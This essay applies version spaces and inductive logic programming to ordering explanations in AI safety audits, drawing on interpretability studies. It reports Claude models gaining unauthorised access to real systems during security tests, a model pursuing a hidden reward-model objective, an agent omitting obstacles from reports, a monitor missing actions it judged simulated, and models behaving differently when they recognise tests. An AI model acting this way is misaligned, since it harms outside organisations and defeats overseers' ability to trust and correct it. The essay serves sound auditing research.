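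Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, replaced the search with a neural network whose layers imitate "and" and "or". They compared it with FastLAS, a conventional rule learner, on identifying birds from lists of attributes and on classifying reports about the space shuttle. FastLAS failed with 200 bird species and on every task in which an item could have several labels. The network learned all the tasks, and the researchers extracted rules from its weights. But beyond 20 species, rounding the weights to get exact rules reduced accuracy, and the loss grew with the number of species. Like Aleph, the network produces only one set of rules.

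### When the boundaries grow too long

Candidate elimination stores only the two boundaries of the version space, but even these can become too large. Suppose the agent omits an obstacle in a task that meets six conditions: there is a deadline, the task is short, one person has both roles, the task is an audit, a client reads the report, and it is the weekend. The auditor then runs three more tasks, each without two of the conditions.

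| Run | Missing conditions | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | omitted |
| 2 | deadline, short | mentioned |
| 3 | same person, audit | mentioned |
| 4 | client, weekend | mentioned |

A single rule that covers run 1 can require only conditions from this list of six. To exclude run 2, it must require a deadline or a short task. To exclude runs 3 and 4, it must likewise require one of two other conditions for each run. The most general explanations each require one condition from every pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. One is that the agent omits the obstacle when a task has a deadline, one person has both roles and a client reads the report.

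Each further honest report that lacks a new pair of conditions doubles the number of members in the general boundary. After 20 such reports it has 1,048,576 members, and after 30 it has more than a billion. The specific boundary still has one member, the rule that requires every condition.

Haussler showed in 1988 that the general boundary can grow exponentially, and in 1989 he proved that the specific boundary can too, once each case contains two objects. For example, if two people take part in every task, there are two ways to match the people in one run with those in the next, and each may lead to a different narrowest rule. Plotkin's least general generalisation avoids this choice by keeping all the pairings in one rule, but that makes the rule longer.

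#### Storing the evidence instead

*Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh et al., 1997) shows that an auditor can do without the boundaries if she can tell whether any hypothesis fits a given set of examples. To find out whether the surviving explanations agree about a new task, she adds the task to her evidence labelled as an omission and checks whether any explanation fits, then repeats the check with it labelled as an honest report. If an explanation fits under only one of the labels, all the surviving explanations predict that label.

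In the example above, she needs only the specific rule and the three honest reports. Suppose a new task isn't an audit, has no deadline and isn't short. The narrowest rule that covers both this task and run 1 requires one person in both roles, a client and the weekend. That rule also covers the honest report in run 2, so no surviving explanation predicts an omission in the new task. If the new task is short but has no deadline and isn't an audit, the narrowest rule that covers it and run 1 covers none of the honest reports, so the surviving explanations disagree and the task is worth running.

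This saves storage but not always time. Haussler proved that with two objects per case, even deciding whether any single rule fits the evidence is NP-complete. He also showed that a learner can avoid this difficulty when the number of objects is fixed, provided it can ask whether every case that a hypothesis covers belongs to the concept it is learning. For the office agent, the question is whether the agent omits the obstacle in every task that a rule covers. A single test can refute this, but a finite number of tests can't prove it.

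### Who supplies the vocabulary?

A faster search doesn't help if the rules can't express the true explanation. Predicate invention lets an ILP system define new predicates during learning, but they often have unhelpful names such as `inv_1`. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the definitions instead, so the new predicates have readable names.

The researchers tested this on nine kinds of poker hand. To keep the models from using prior knowledge of poker, they presented each hand as a train, with suits as the shapes of its cars and ranks as their loads. On its own, Aleph learned six of the nine concepts when each card had a fixed position, and none when the positions were not fixed. For the remaining experiments, the researchers used this harder version and counted only an exactly correct rule as a success.

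| Method | Average success over seven language models |
|---|---|
| language model proposes predicates once | 58% |
| language model criticises and revises its own predicates | 73% |
| a program runs the predicates on examples and returns the results | 80% |

The last method showed the language model what each proposed predicate returned for positive examples and counter-examples. This feedback helped more than self-criticism did. The system also saved useful predicates for later concepts, and without these saved predicates the success rate fell from 80% to 67%.

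Yu and colleagues' system also checks whether its vocabulary is missing predicates. It runs a quick search from a few positive examples, and if every rule it finds covers only the example it started from, it requests new predicates. An auditor could treat the same result as a sign that the vocabulary may be incomplete.

An invented predicate can only combine facts that somebody has recorded. A system can define "these cards have the same suit" only if each card's suit was recorded. If the office agent omits obstacles when the reader has asked for a short report, but the records don't include that request, the auditor has to go back to the original messages.

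#### Labelling every run

Each new predicate also needs a value for every run, so 50 predicates and 10,000 runs require 500,000 labels. A language model could read the transcripts and supply the labels, but a 1% error rate would leave 5,000 of them wrong.

People make such errors too. In the bird dataset that Baugh and colleagues used, paid volunteers had labelled each photograph with 312 attributes, but inconsistently. The researchers replaced these labels with the median for each species, which gave every bird of a species the same description. That is reasonable for identifying species, but an auditor who gave every run of one kind the same majority label would erase the exceptions she is looking for.

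A wrong label doesn't affect which rule θ-subsumes which, since that depends only on their wording. It affects which rules survive, and the kind of error determines which end of the order suffers:

- Suppose the labeller wrongly records a deadline for e3, the run with an honest report. The deadline explanation now seems to cover an honest report, so the auditor discards it and everything more general.
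- Suppose instead that the labeller misses the deadline in e2, a run with an omission. The deadline explanation now seems to miss an omission, so she discards it and everything more specific, including the combined explanation.

Under strict elimination, more testing makes it more likely that a labelling error will eliminate a true explanation. Suppose the deadline explanation is true and each deadline label is right 99% of the time. A single wrong label eliminates the explanation, so its chance of surviving 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 300 runs, the chance is 5%.

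Labelling errors can also distort an order that relies on background knowledge. If the labeller fails to record the deadline for even a few audits, the deadline explanation no longer looks more general than the audit explanation.

*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) describes a method that builds a separate version space for each piece of information and keeps the hypotheses that belong to all of them. If the auditor isn't sure whether a task had a deadline, she can include in that run's version space every explanation that fits either label. She will eliminate fewer explanations, but she is less likely to discard the true one.

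Methods that tolerate noise, such as MaxSynth, also help when labelling errors are random, but a language model's errors may follow a pattern. If it never labels "by the end of the day" as a deadline, every run with that phrase wrongly counts as evidence against the deadline explanation, and repeating those runs adds more false evidence. The auditor should check a sample of labels by hand for each predicate. She should also hide the agent's report from the labeller, so that the outcome can't influence the description of the task.

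### Explanations with a guarantee

For a small network, a solver can determine whether the network behaves in a certain way on every input that a rule covers, which tests can't do. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain classifiers. In the paper, a *logical explanation* is a condition that at least one input meets and that guarantees the network's classification for every input that meets it. Its *impact space* is the set of all inputs that meet the condition.

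One explanation is more general than another if its impact space contains the other's. An SMT solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, can check this exactly. It searches for an input that meets the narrower condition but not the broader one. If it proves none exists, the narrower condition implies the broader one.

The paper includes a toy network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. The network puts the input (1, 1, 3) in class 1. The most specific explanation of this result is the input itself, and its impact space is a single point. A broader explanation is that the second input is no larger than the sum of the other two, which are not both zero. Some earlier methods can't express this relation between inputs because they give each input its own range.

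#### How the solver finds them

The solver starts from an actual input and proves that the network can't put it in any other class. A second step uses this proof to find a broader condition that still guarantees the result. The difficulty is that each neuron in these networks is either active or inactive, so 200 neurons could in principle have 2²⁰⁰ combinations of states.

Kolárik and colleagues compared four ways of handling this:

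- *Direct* gives the solver the whole network without any hints.
- *Guide-all* suggests which state to try first for each neuron.
- *Fix-all* holds each neuron in the state it has for the original input, and adds that restriction to the explanation.
- *Hybrid* leaves some neurons free. These are the ones that change state when a small change to the input changes the classification.

The test networks had 1 to 14 hidden layers for images and 1 to 8 for medical data, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. The inputs ranged from 13 medical measurements to 3,072 numbers describing an image. The Direct method always ran out of time on networks with more than four hidden layers, while the new methods could explain much deeper ones. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods ran out of time.

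#### Comparing the explanations in pairs

For networks that predict heart attack risk, the researchers compared the impact spaces of explanations that different methods produced for the same input. They did this only for networks with one to four hidden layers, because the checks took a great deal of computation for deeper networks.

| Relation between the explanations | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
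| Direct and Guide-all are equivalent | 98% |
| Fix-all is at least as general as Guide-all | 100% |
| Hybrid is at least as general as Guide-all | 95% |
| Fix-all is at least as general as Hybrid | 98% |

Fix-all gave the most general explanations, which is surprising because it restricts the network most. The paper suggests that the restricted region is still large and that its simpler constraints are easier to generalise.

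The order was this tidy only because the method used to generalise stays close to the original input. With methods that generalise more freely, two impact spaces often overlapped without either containing the other, as with the deadline and same-person explanations.

Each of these explanations comes with a proof, so they don't compete with each other as the auditor's candidates do. When one is broader than another, both are true and the broader one is more informative. But each gives only a sufficient condition, so the network may behave the same way outside the impact space. For example, the toy network also puts the inputs 2, 4 and 1 in class 1, although 4 is larger than 2 + 1.

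#### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the pairwise checks had 200 hidden neurons and about 8,500 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The deepest image network had about 189,000 parameters. Gemma-2-2B, the small language model whose features Zhang and colleagues tried to order, has more than two billion, over 200,000 times as many as the largest network in the pairwise checks. Qwen3-235B has about 28 million times as many as that network.

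Kolárik and colleagues tested the method only on simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, though it should extend to other types. Their explanations could take up hundreds of megabytes, so people need further tools to read them. Applying the method to text also requires defining a region that contains all tasks with a deadline, which is the problem described earlier for circuits.

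A probe that reads a language model's activations is much closer to the size these solvers can handle. If the office agent's company used a probe to detect time pressure, a solver might be able to prove which activations trigger the probe. Kolárik and colleagues did not try this. The proof would apply only to the probe, not to the agent.

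## What would the ordering add to a safety audit?

Ordering explanations is worth an auditor's time only if it improves on what auditors already do. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 propose explanations of a model's behaviour, test them by experiment and log the ones that fail, so they already collect much of the information needed to order them. But none of these systems, and no published audit, appears to have arranged its explanations from specific to general.

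### What auditors already record

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduce a system called CHIVE that explains surprising behaviour by editing prompts. It works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. A language model picks out surprising behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it.
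3. An agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

The agent's report lists the causes it found, the hypotheses it refuted and the rates before and after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range mislead the model.

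That explanation is more general than "the names max and min mislead the model", and the test with "upper" and "lower" distinguished between the two. The agent therefore moved from a specific explanation to a more general one without a written order to follow. With a written order, that test would have been a routine step rather than something the agent had to think of.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. But CHIVE covers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses, so it would miss most of what a safety auditor worries about.

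Other agents explain a model's internals. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built one called HyVE and tested it on 84 small circuits with 163 components whose roles were known. HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about its role and tests the hypothesis by intervening on the network. HyVE adds a refuted hypothesis to the prompt for its next attempt, and makes at most three attempts.

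HyVE described the circuit's overall task correctly in 25% to 83% of cases, depending on which language model it used. It was weakest at testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker tests. HyVE's verdict is either "supported" or "refuted", so a failed hypothesis doesn't automatically rule out broader or narrower ones, as it would in Popper's account.

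Two further systems keep several explanations of a feature at once. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four and accepts, rejects or refines each one after testing it. One feature had previously been described as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". In the tests it didn't activate on "won't" or "don't", so SAGE narrowed the description to "can't". *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests each hypothesis on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. A revised hypothesis beat the initial one for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. The system ranks hypotheses by score, so its output doesn't show whether one contains another.

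#### A control for each claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about internals, under which researchers pair each positive result with a control that lacks the specific thing the claim is about. The test case was whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the hint as the reason.

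Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented the hinted option, to see whether the models used the hint without mentioning it. In one model, editing this direction had a clear effect while the model produced its explanation, and a larger effect than editing a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the hint named.

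Here too, a narrow claim, that editing the hint's direction changes the computation, competes with a broader one, that editing any direction fitted this way does. Editing the scrambled direction helps separate them, because only the broader claim predicts that this will change the computation. Ordering the explanations from specific to general would lead a researcher to such controls, just as it leads the auditor to tasks that break one condition at a time.

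When a claim fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established", since the model may use the hint in a way the experiment couldn't detect. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits in the two conditions differed in size, which weakens that result.

### From an odd habit to a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a hidden quirk and measure how well an auditor or a tool can uncover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a model whose quirk was a hidden objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A hidden objective is a good test for an ordering because it can show up as a single habit.

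Here is an invented model for such a game. During training, a *reward model*, which is a program that scores answers, favoured some traits that people don't want. Researchers have published a list of 20 such biases. One is that poems score higher if they end with a compliment to the reader, and another is that code scores higher with a joke in its comments. An auditor notices the compliments and considers three explanations:

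- the habit explanation: the model ends poems with a compliment;
- the list explanation: the model shows every trait on the list;
- the objective explanation: the model shows any trait that the reward model favours.

In the rules below, R is a reply, H a habit and K a kind of reply, such as a poem.

```
shows(R,compliment) :- kind(R,poem).
shows(R,H) :- kind(R,K), listed(H,K).
shows(R,H) :- kind(R,K), favoured(H,K).
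```

No rule here θ-subsumes another. The auditor can order them only by adding the background knowledge that compliments in poems are on the list and that the reward model favours everything on it.

```
listed(compliment,poem).
favoured(H,K) :- listed(H,K).
```

Chaining the third rule with the second piece of background knowledge gives the list explanation, and chaining the list explanation with the first piece gives the habit explanation. From most general to most specific, the order is therefore objective, list, habit.

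More poems won't help her choose, because all three explanations predict compliments. A request for code separates the habit explanation from the other two, which predict a joke. To separate the list explanation from the objective explanation, she needs a trait the reward model favours that isn't on the list. For example, she could give the model a document describing a newly discovered bias and see whether it adopts the trait. An ordinary model might also take the document as a hint, so she should run the same test on a model without the quirk.

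A model that doesn't adopt the new trait may not have understood that the reward model favours that trait, so the third rule should refer to what the model believes the reward model favours. This also changes the order, because the objective explanation then covers the list explanation only if the model knows about every bias on the list, which nobody can read directly from a transcript.

The difference matters for fixing the model. If the objective explanation is true, the model may still pick up the next bias it learns about, even after the company trains away all 20 habits.

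#### Why success in a game may not carry over

Tools that read a model's activations have helped auditors in these games, including with models from Marks and colleagues' work. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools also help with behaviour that nobody planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also use one tool, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in words.

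None of the tools improved its predictions. On Gemma-3-27B, they changed the score, which has a maximum of 1, by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. In one tool's output, an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

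Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easier to find because it adds concepts to the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. An ordering needs the link between a condition and a behaviour, which is still missing, so for now an auditor has to get it from experiments.

### A misconfigured test or a disregard for evidence?

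A real investigation depended on the same kind of choice between a narrow explanation and a broader one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

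Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. On this explanation, a model acts against outside systems when it mistakes them for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which gives a broader explanation: the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

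The two explanations differ when a model has good reason to think a system is real. To test such cases, Anthropic took the original transcripts, edited the evidence just before a decision and let the model continue many times.

| Model | Acts with no edit | Acts after added signs that the system is real | Acts after an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 45% | about 45% | 0% |
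| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% | 0% |

The added signs raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. This is strong evidence against the idea that it acted only because of an honest mistake. Telling it explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, though in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The explanation "it ignores whether systems are real" would therefore be too broad.

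Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation. When asked, it usually said the company was real but claimed to have permission. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced its rate of action to 23%, and a direct note prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The single claim that Claude models dismiss evidence that a situation is real would therefore misdescribe this case.

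Anthropic also found that whether Mythos 5 stopped depended on how recently it had read a reminder of the task's limits, a condition few people would have put in a vocabulary in advance. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These results have weaknesses. Language models graded most of the outputs, and some replays started from transcripts in which the model had already misbehaved, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in the training data and didn't find one.

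Anthropic designed the right experiments without an ordering, but one might have helped in July, when the company based its explanation largely on the models' own statements. A list of the cases that only a broader explanation covers would have included the case where the model has reason to think the system is real, which no experiment had tested.

### A minimal record

An auditor could record the useful part of the ordering in four entries. This proposal follows from the methods described so far, and nobody appears to have tried it in an audit. The table shows the record for the office agent after its first three runs and for Mythos 5 after the edited transcripts. For Mythos 5, a condition counts as producing the behaviour if the model acted in at least a quarter of runs.

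| Entry | Office agent | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | deadline; task length; same person assigns and reads | security exercise; signs that the system is real; explicit statement that it is real; reminder of limits in the latest turn |
| Specific boundary | deadline and same person | security exercise, no statement, no recent reminder |
| General boundary | deadline; same person | no statement, no recent reminder |
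| Untested region between them | rushed tasks with two people; unhurried tasks with one person | other kinds of task with neither a statement nor a recent reminder |
| Next test | a rushed task with two people | a software task with neither |

The two boundary rows here are a single entry. In the Mythos 5 column, neither boundary includes the signs that the system is real, because the model acted whether or not they were present.

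Anthropic has partly explored the last region. It gave Mythos 5 simulated software, data and operations tasks that the model couldn't finish within its limits, and the model tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs. This result supports the broader explanation, but the tasks differed from the original exercise in several ways and none involved a real system.

The auditor should also record who assigned the labels and what they saw. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A language model that labels runs for an audit could make the same mistake, so the auditor should hide both the report and the agent's reasoning from it.

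Some untested cases fall outside the region between the boundaries. For example, the office agent's surviving explanations all predict an honest report on a short, unhurried task with two people, but no run has tested this. The auditor should note beside each kind of task how many runs there were and how many ended in an omission. The counts also let her work out how high the rate of omissions could still be where she has seen none.

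An auditor can test every kind of task only when the list of conditions is short. A thorough CHIVE investigation runs enough experiments to cover all eight kinds of task for the office agent. With five yes/no conditions there would be 32 kinds, and the auditor would have to use the boundaries to choose which ones to test.

### Which of ILP's safety properties carry over?

Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, asked whether inductive logic programming (ILP) could be safer than neural networks. They found six advantages when the program ILP learns does the task itself. An auditor would use ILP to describe a network that still does the task, so several of these advantages are lost.

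| Advantage | When the rules do the task | When the rules describe a network |
|---|---|---|
| One can add requirements | the program has to meet them | they limit the description, not the network |
| Renaming things has no effect | true | true of the rules, but perhaps not of the network |
| The user controls which hypotheses count | true | true |
| One can prove properties | the proof is about the system | the proof is about the description |
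| One can edit the result | the behaviour changes | only the description changes |
| People can read the result | true | true if the predicates are clear |

Adding requirements to the background knowledge can even do harm. If the auditor adds that the agent never omits obstacles from reports to clients, because company policy forbids it, the learner will reject every explanation that predicts such an omission, even when the agent does omit obstacles. Requirements therefore belong in the list of things to test.

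Renaming shows how far a network can differ from its description. An ILP system learns the same rule if `max` and `min` are renamed throughout its data, but Gemma almost stopped making its mistake when they were renamed in the code it was reading.

A proof about the rules applies to the network only where the rules correctly predict what the network does. If the combined explanation of the office agent matches its behaviour on 990 of 1,000 tasks, a proof that the rules never predict an omission for two people doesn't rule out such an omission on the other ten.

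The auditor can still control and read the hypotheses. Restricting them makes it possible to learn from few examples, but Leech and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions come close to writing the answer by hand and can exclude the right one. The evidence on readability is slight. In one study of 16 people, seeing a learned program helped them apply a concept they couldn't work out themselves, though complex programs helped less.

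Leech and colleagues also stress that ILP works well only on data that are already symbolic, and that it tends to lose its advantages when combined with neural networks. Transcripts are not symbolic, so the auditor depends on whoever converts them into symbolic facts.

One of their suggestions fits an audit better than the six advantages do. People often can't define safe behaviour but can give examples of it. ILP could learn a rule from those examples, which people could read and correct before passing it to another system. For the office agent, such a rule might define which obstacles a report has to mention. The rule would set a standard for the agent rather than describe how the agent works, so it wouldn't need to match the agent's behaviour. The auditor could use it to decide whether a report omits an obstacle it should mention.

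### Can language models propose the broad explanation?

An auditor will probably ask a language model to suggest explanations, and the model may suggest only narrow ones. Sun and Saparov (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* using invented categories arranged in a tree. In one puzzle, sorples are dropants and dropants are gompers. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The best explanation is that every gomper is rainy.

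An answer counted as *weakly* correct if it explained all the observations, and *strongly* correct if it also matched the simplest explanation. When a puzzle had one missing fact and a tree of height one, the first models tested all scored above 80% on both measures. Scores dropped sharply with several missing facts and taller trees. Two more capable models, GPT-5.4 and o3, came close to perfect weak scores on the shorter trees but had notably lower strong scores. They could explain the evidence, but often not with the simplest, most general rules.

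A third score measures how often each hypothesis is used on average. In one example, three hypotheses explain everything and each is used three times, an average of 3. A wordier answer replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

An auditor could easily get an explanation that is too specific. Suppose the office agent omits obstacles when it handles invoices, payroll and tax returns. A language model might propose a separate rule for each task, when the broader explanation is that the agent omits obstacles in all finance tasks. The three rules fit the records perfectly, but a company relying on them wouldn't know to expect the same omissions in expense claims.

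Some models also reversed the relation between categories, concluding that all mammals are cats rather than that all cats are mammals. If a model makes this mistake with background knowledge about audits and deadlines, it reverses part of the ordering. Other answers repeated an observation as its own explanation.

Broad proposals do well on Sun and Saparov's puzzles because the simplest explanation is right by design. A real model's behaviour may have exceptions, so a broad proposal about it needs to be tested.

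Karvonen and colleagues are more optimistic about models' ability to propose causes. They described four puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five explanations of each. For every behaviour, the cause that researchers had found with an interpretability tool was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a strong model can usually get approximately the right answer within 10 to 100 guesses, so choosing among the guesses is the harder task.

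Four published cases are a small sample, and a guess can name the right cause but give it the wrong scope. An auditor can compensate for this by having the language model suggest the conditions and a conventional program build the ordering of explanations. From "omits obstacles in payroll tasks with a deadline", the program would produce broader versions covering "payroll tasks", "tasks with a deadline" and, given a list of departments, "finance tasks with a deadline". The auditor would then see these broader explanations even if the language model never mentioned them.

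### Would something simpler do?

When there are only a few competing explanations, a plain list of them works almost as well as the ordering. The auditor's first table of what her three candidates predict was such a list, and she could read it without θ-subsumption. Existing agents could produce one with little extra work.

A plain list contains only the explanations somebody thought of. It doesn't show which explanations a failed test rules out together, or prompt the auditor to drop each condition in turn. She can get much of that prompting by adding a column for what each explanation would still cover with one condition removed. A full version space becomes worth the effort when there are too many conditions to check by eye and a program can supply the labels. Neither a list nor a version space can separate mechanisms that predict the same behaviour everywhere.

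Bayesian weights, which suit an agent that behaves partly at random, can hide a lack of evidence. Suppose an auditor starts with 90% on the combined explanation and 10% on the deadline explanation. If all her tests fall outside the gap between them, both explanations predict every result equally well, so the weights stay at 90% and 10% after a thousand runs. Someone who sees only the final figures may take 90% as the result of those runs, when it's her original guess. Reporting the number of tests in the gap alongside the weights would prevent this.

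The same caution applies to preferring simple explanations. Sun and Saparov justify their third score with a Bayesian argument, but they assume from the start that theories with fewer basic claims are more probable, so the preference comes from that assumption and not from the observations.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. To see what happens otherwise, add the predicate `test(E)` to the office agent's vocabulary. Every run in the auditor's records is a test, so she can't separate these two rules:

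```
omits(E) :- deadline(E).
omits(E) :- deadline(E), test(E).
```

The gap between them contains every rushed task in real use. The opposite case, in which the agent omits obstacles only when it isn't in a test, is worse because all her runs end in honest reports and "never omits" fits them perfectly. A list, a set of weights and a version space all fail in the same way, because none has evidence from outside the tests.

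Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to reproduce the incidents in simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. So the simulations can't show whether a model that says this is dismissing evidence or has noticed that it's in a test. Recognising the test may also have made the models behave worse than they would in real use.

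Asking the model doesn't settle which explanation is right. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when it was assured that the answer was private. Reading its activations helped only a little. In its reasoning, the model described its surroundings as simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these, its activations showed a sign that the surroundings were real, but the tool used to find these signs sometimes produces false findings.

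Karvonen and colleagues give a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested as an example of a cause that no clean edit to the prompt can isolate. Their negative results for activation-reading tools are most worrying for causes like this, because an auditor has the fewest other ways to check for them.

She can reduce the problem by replaying real records, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, or by starting from real conversations, as CHIVE mostly does. A model may find this material harder to recognise as a test, although an edit can reveal that it is one. She can also compare test results with a hand-checked sample of the agent's ordinary work. Until she has made that comparison, her record should list all real use as untested.
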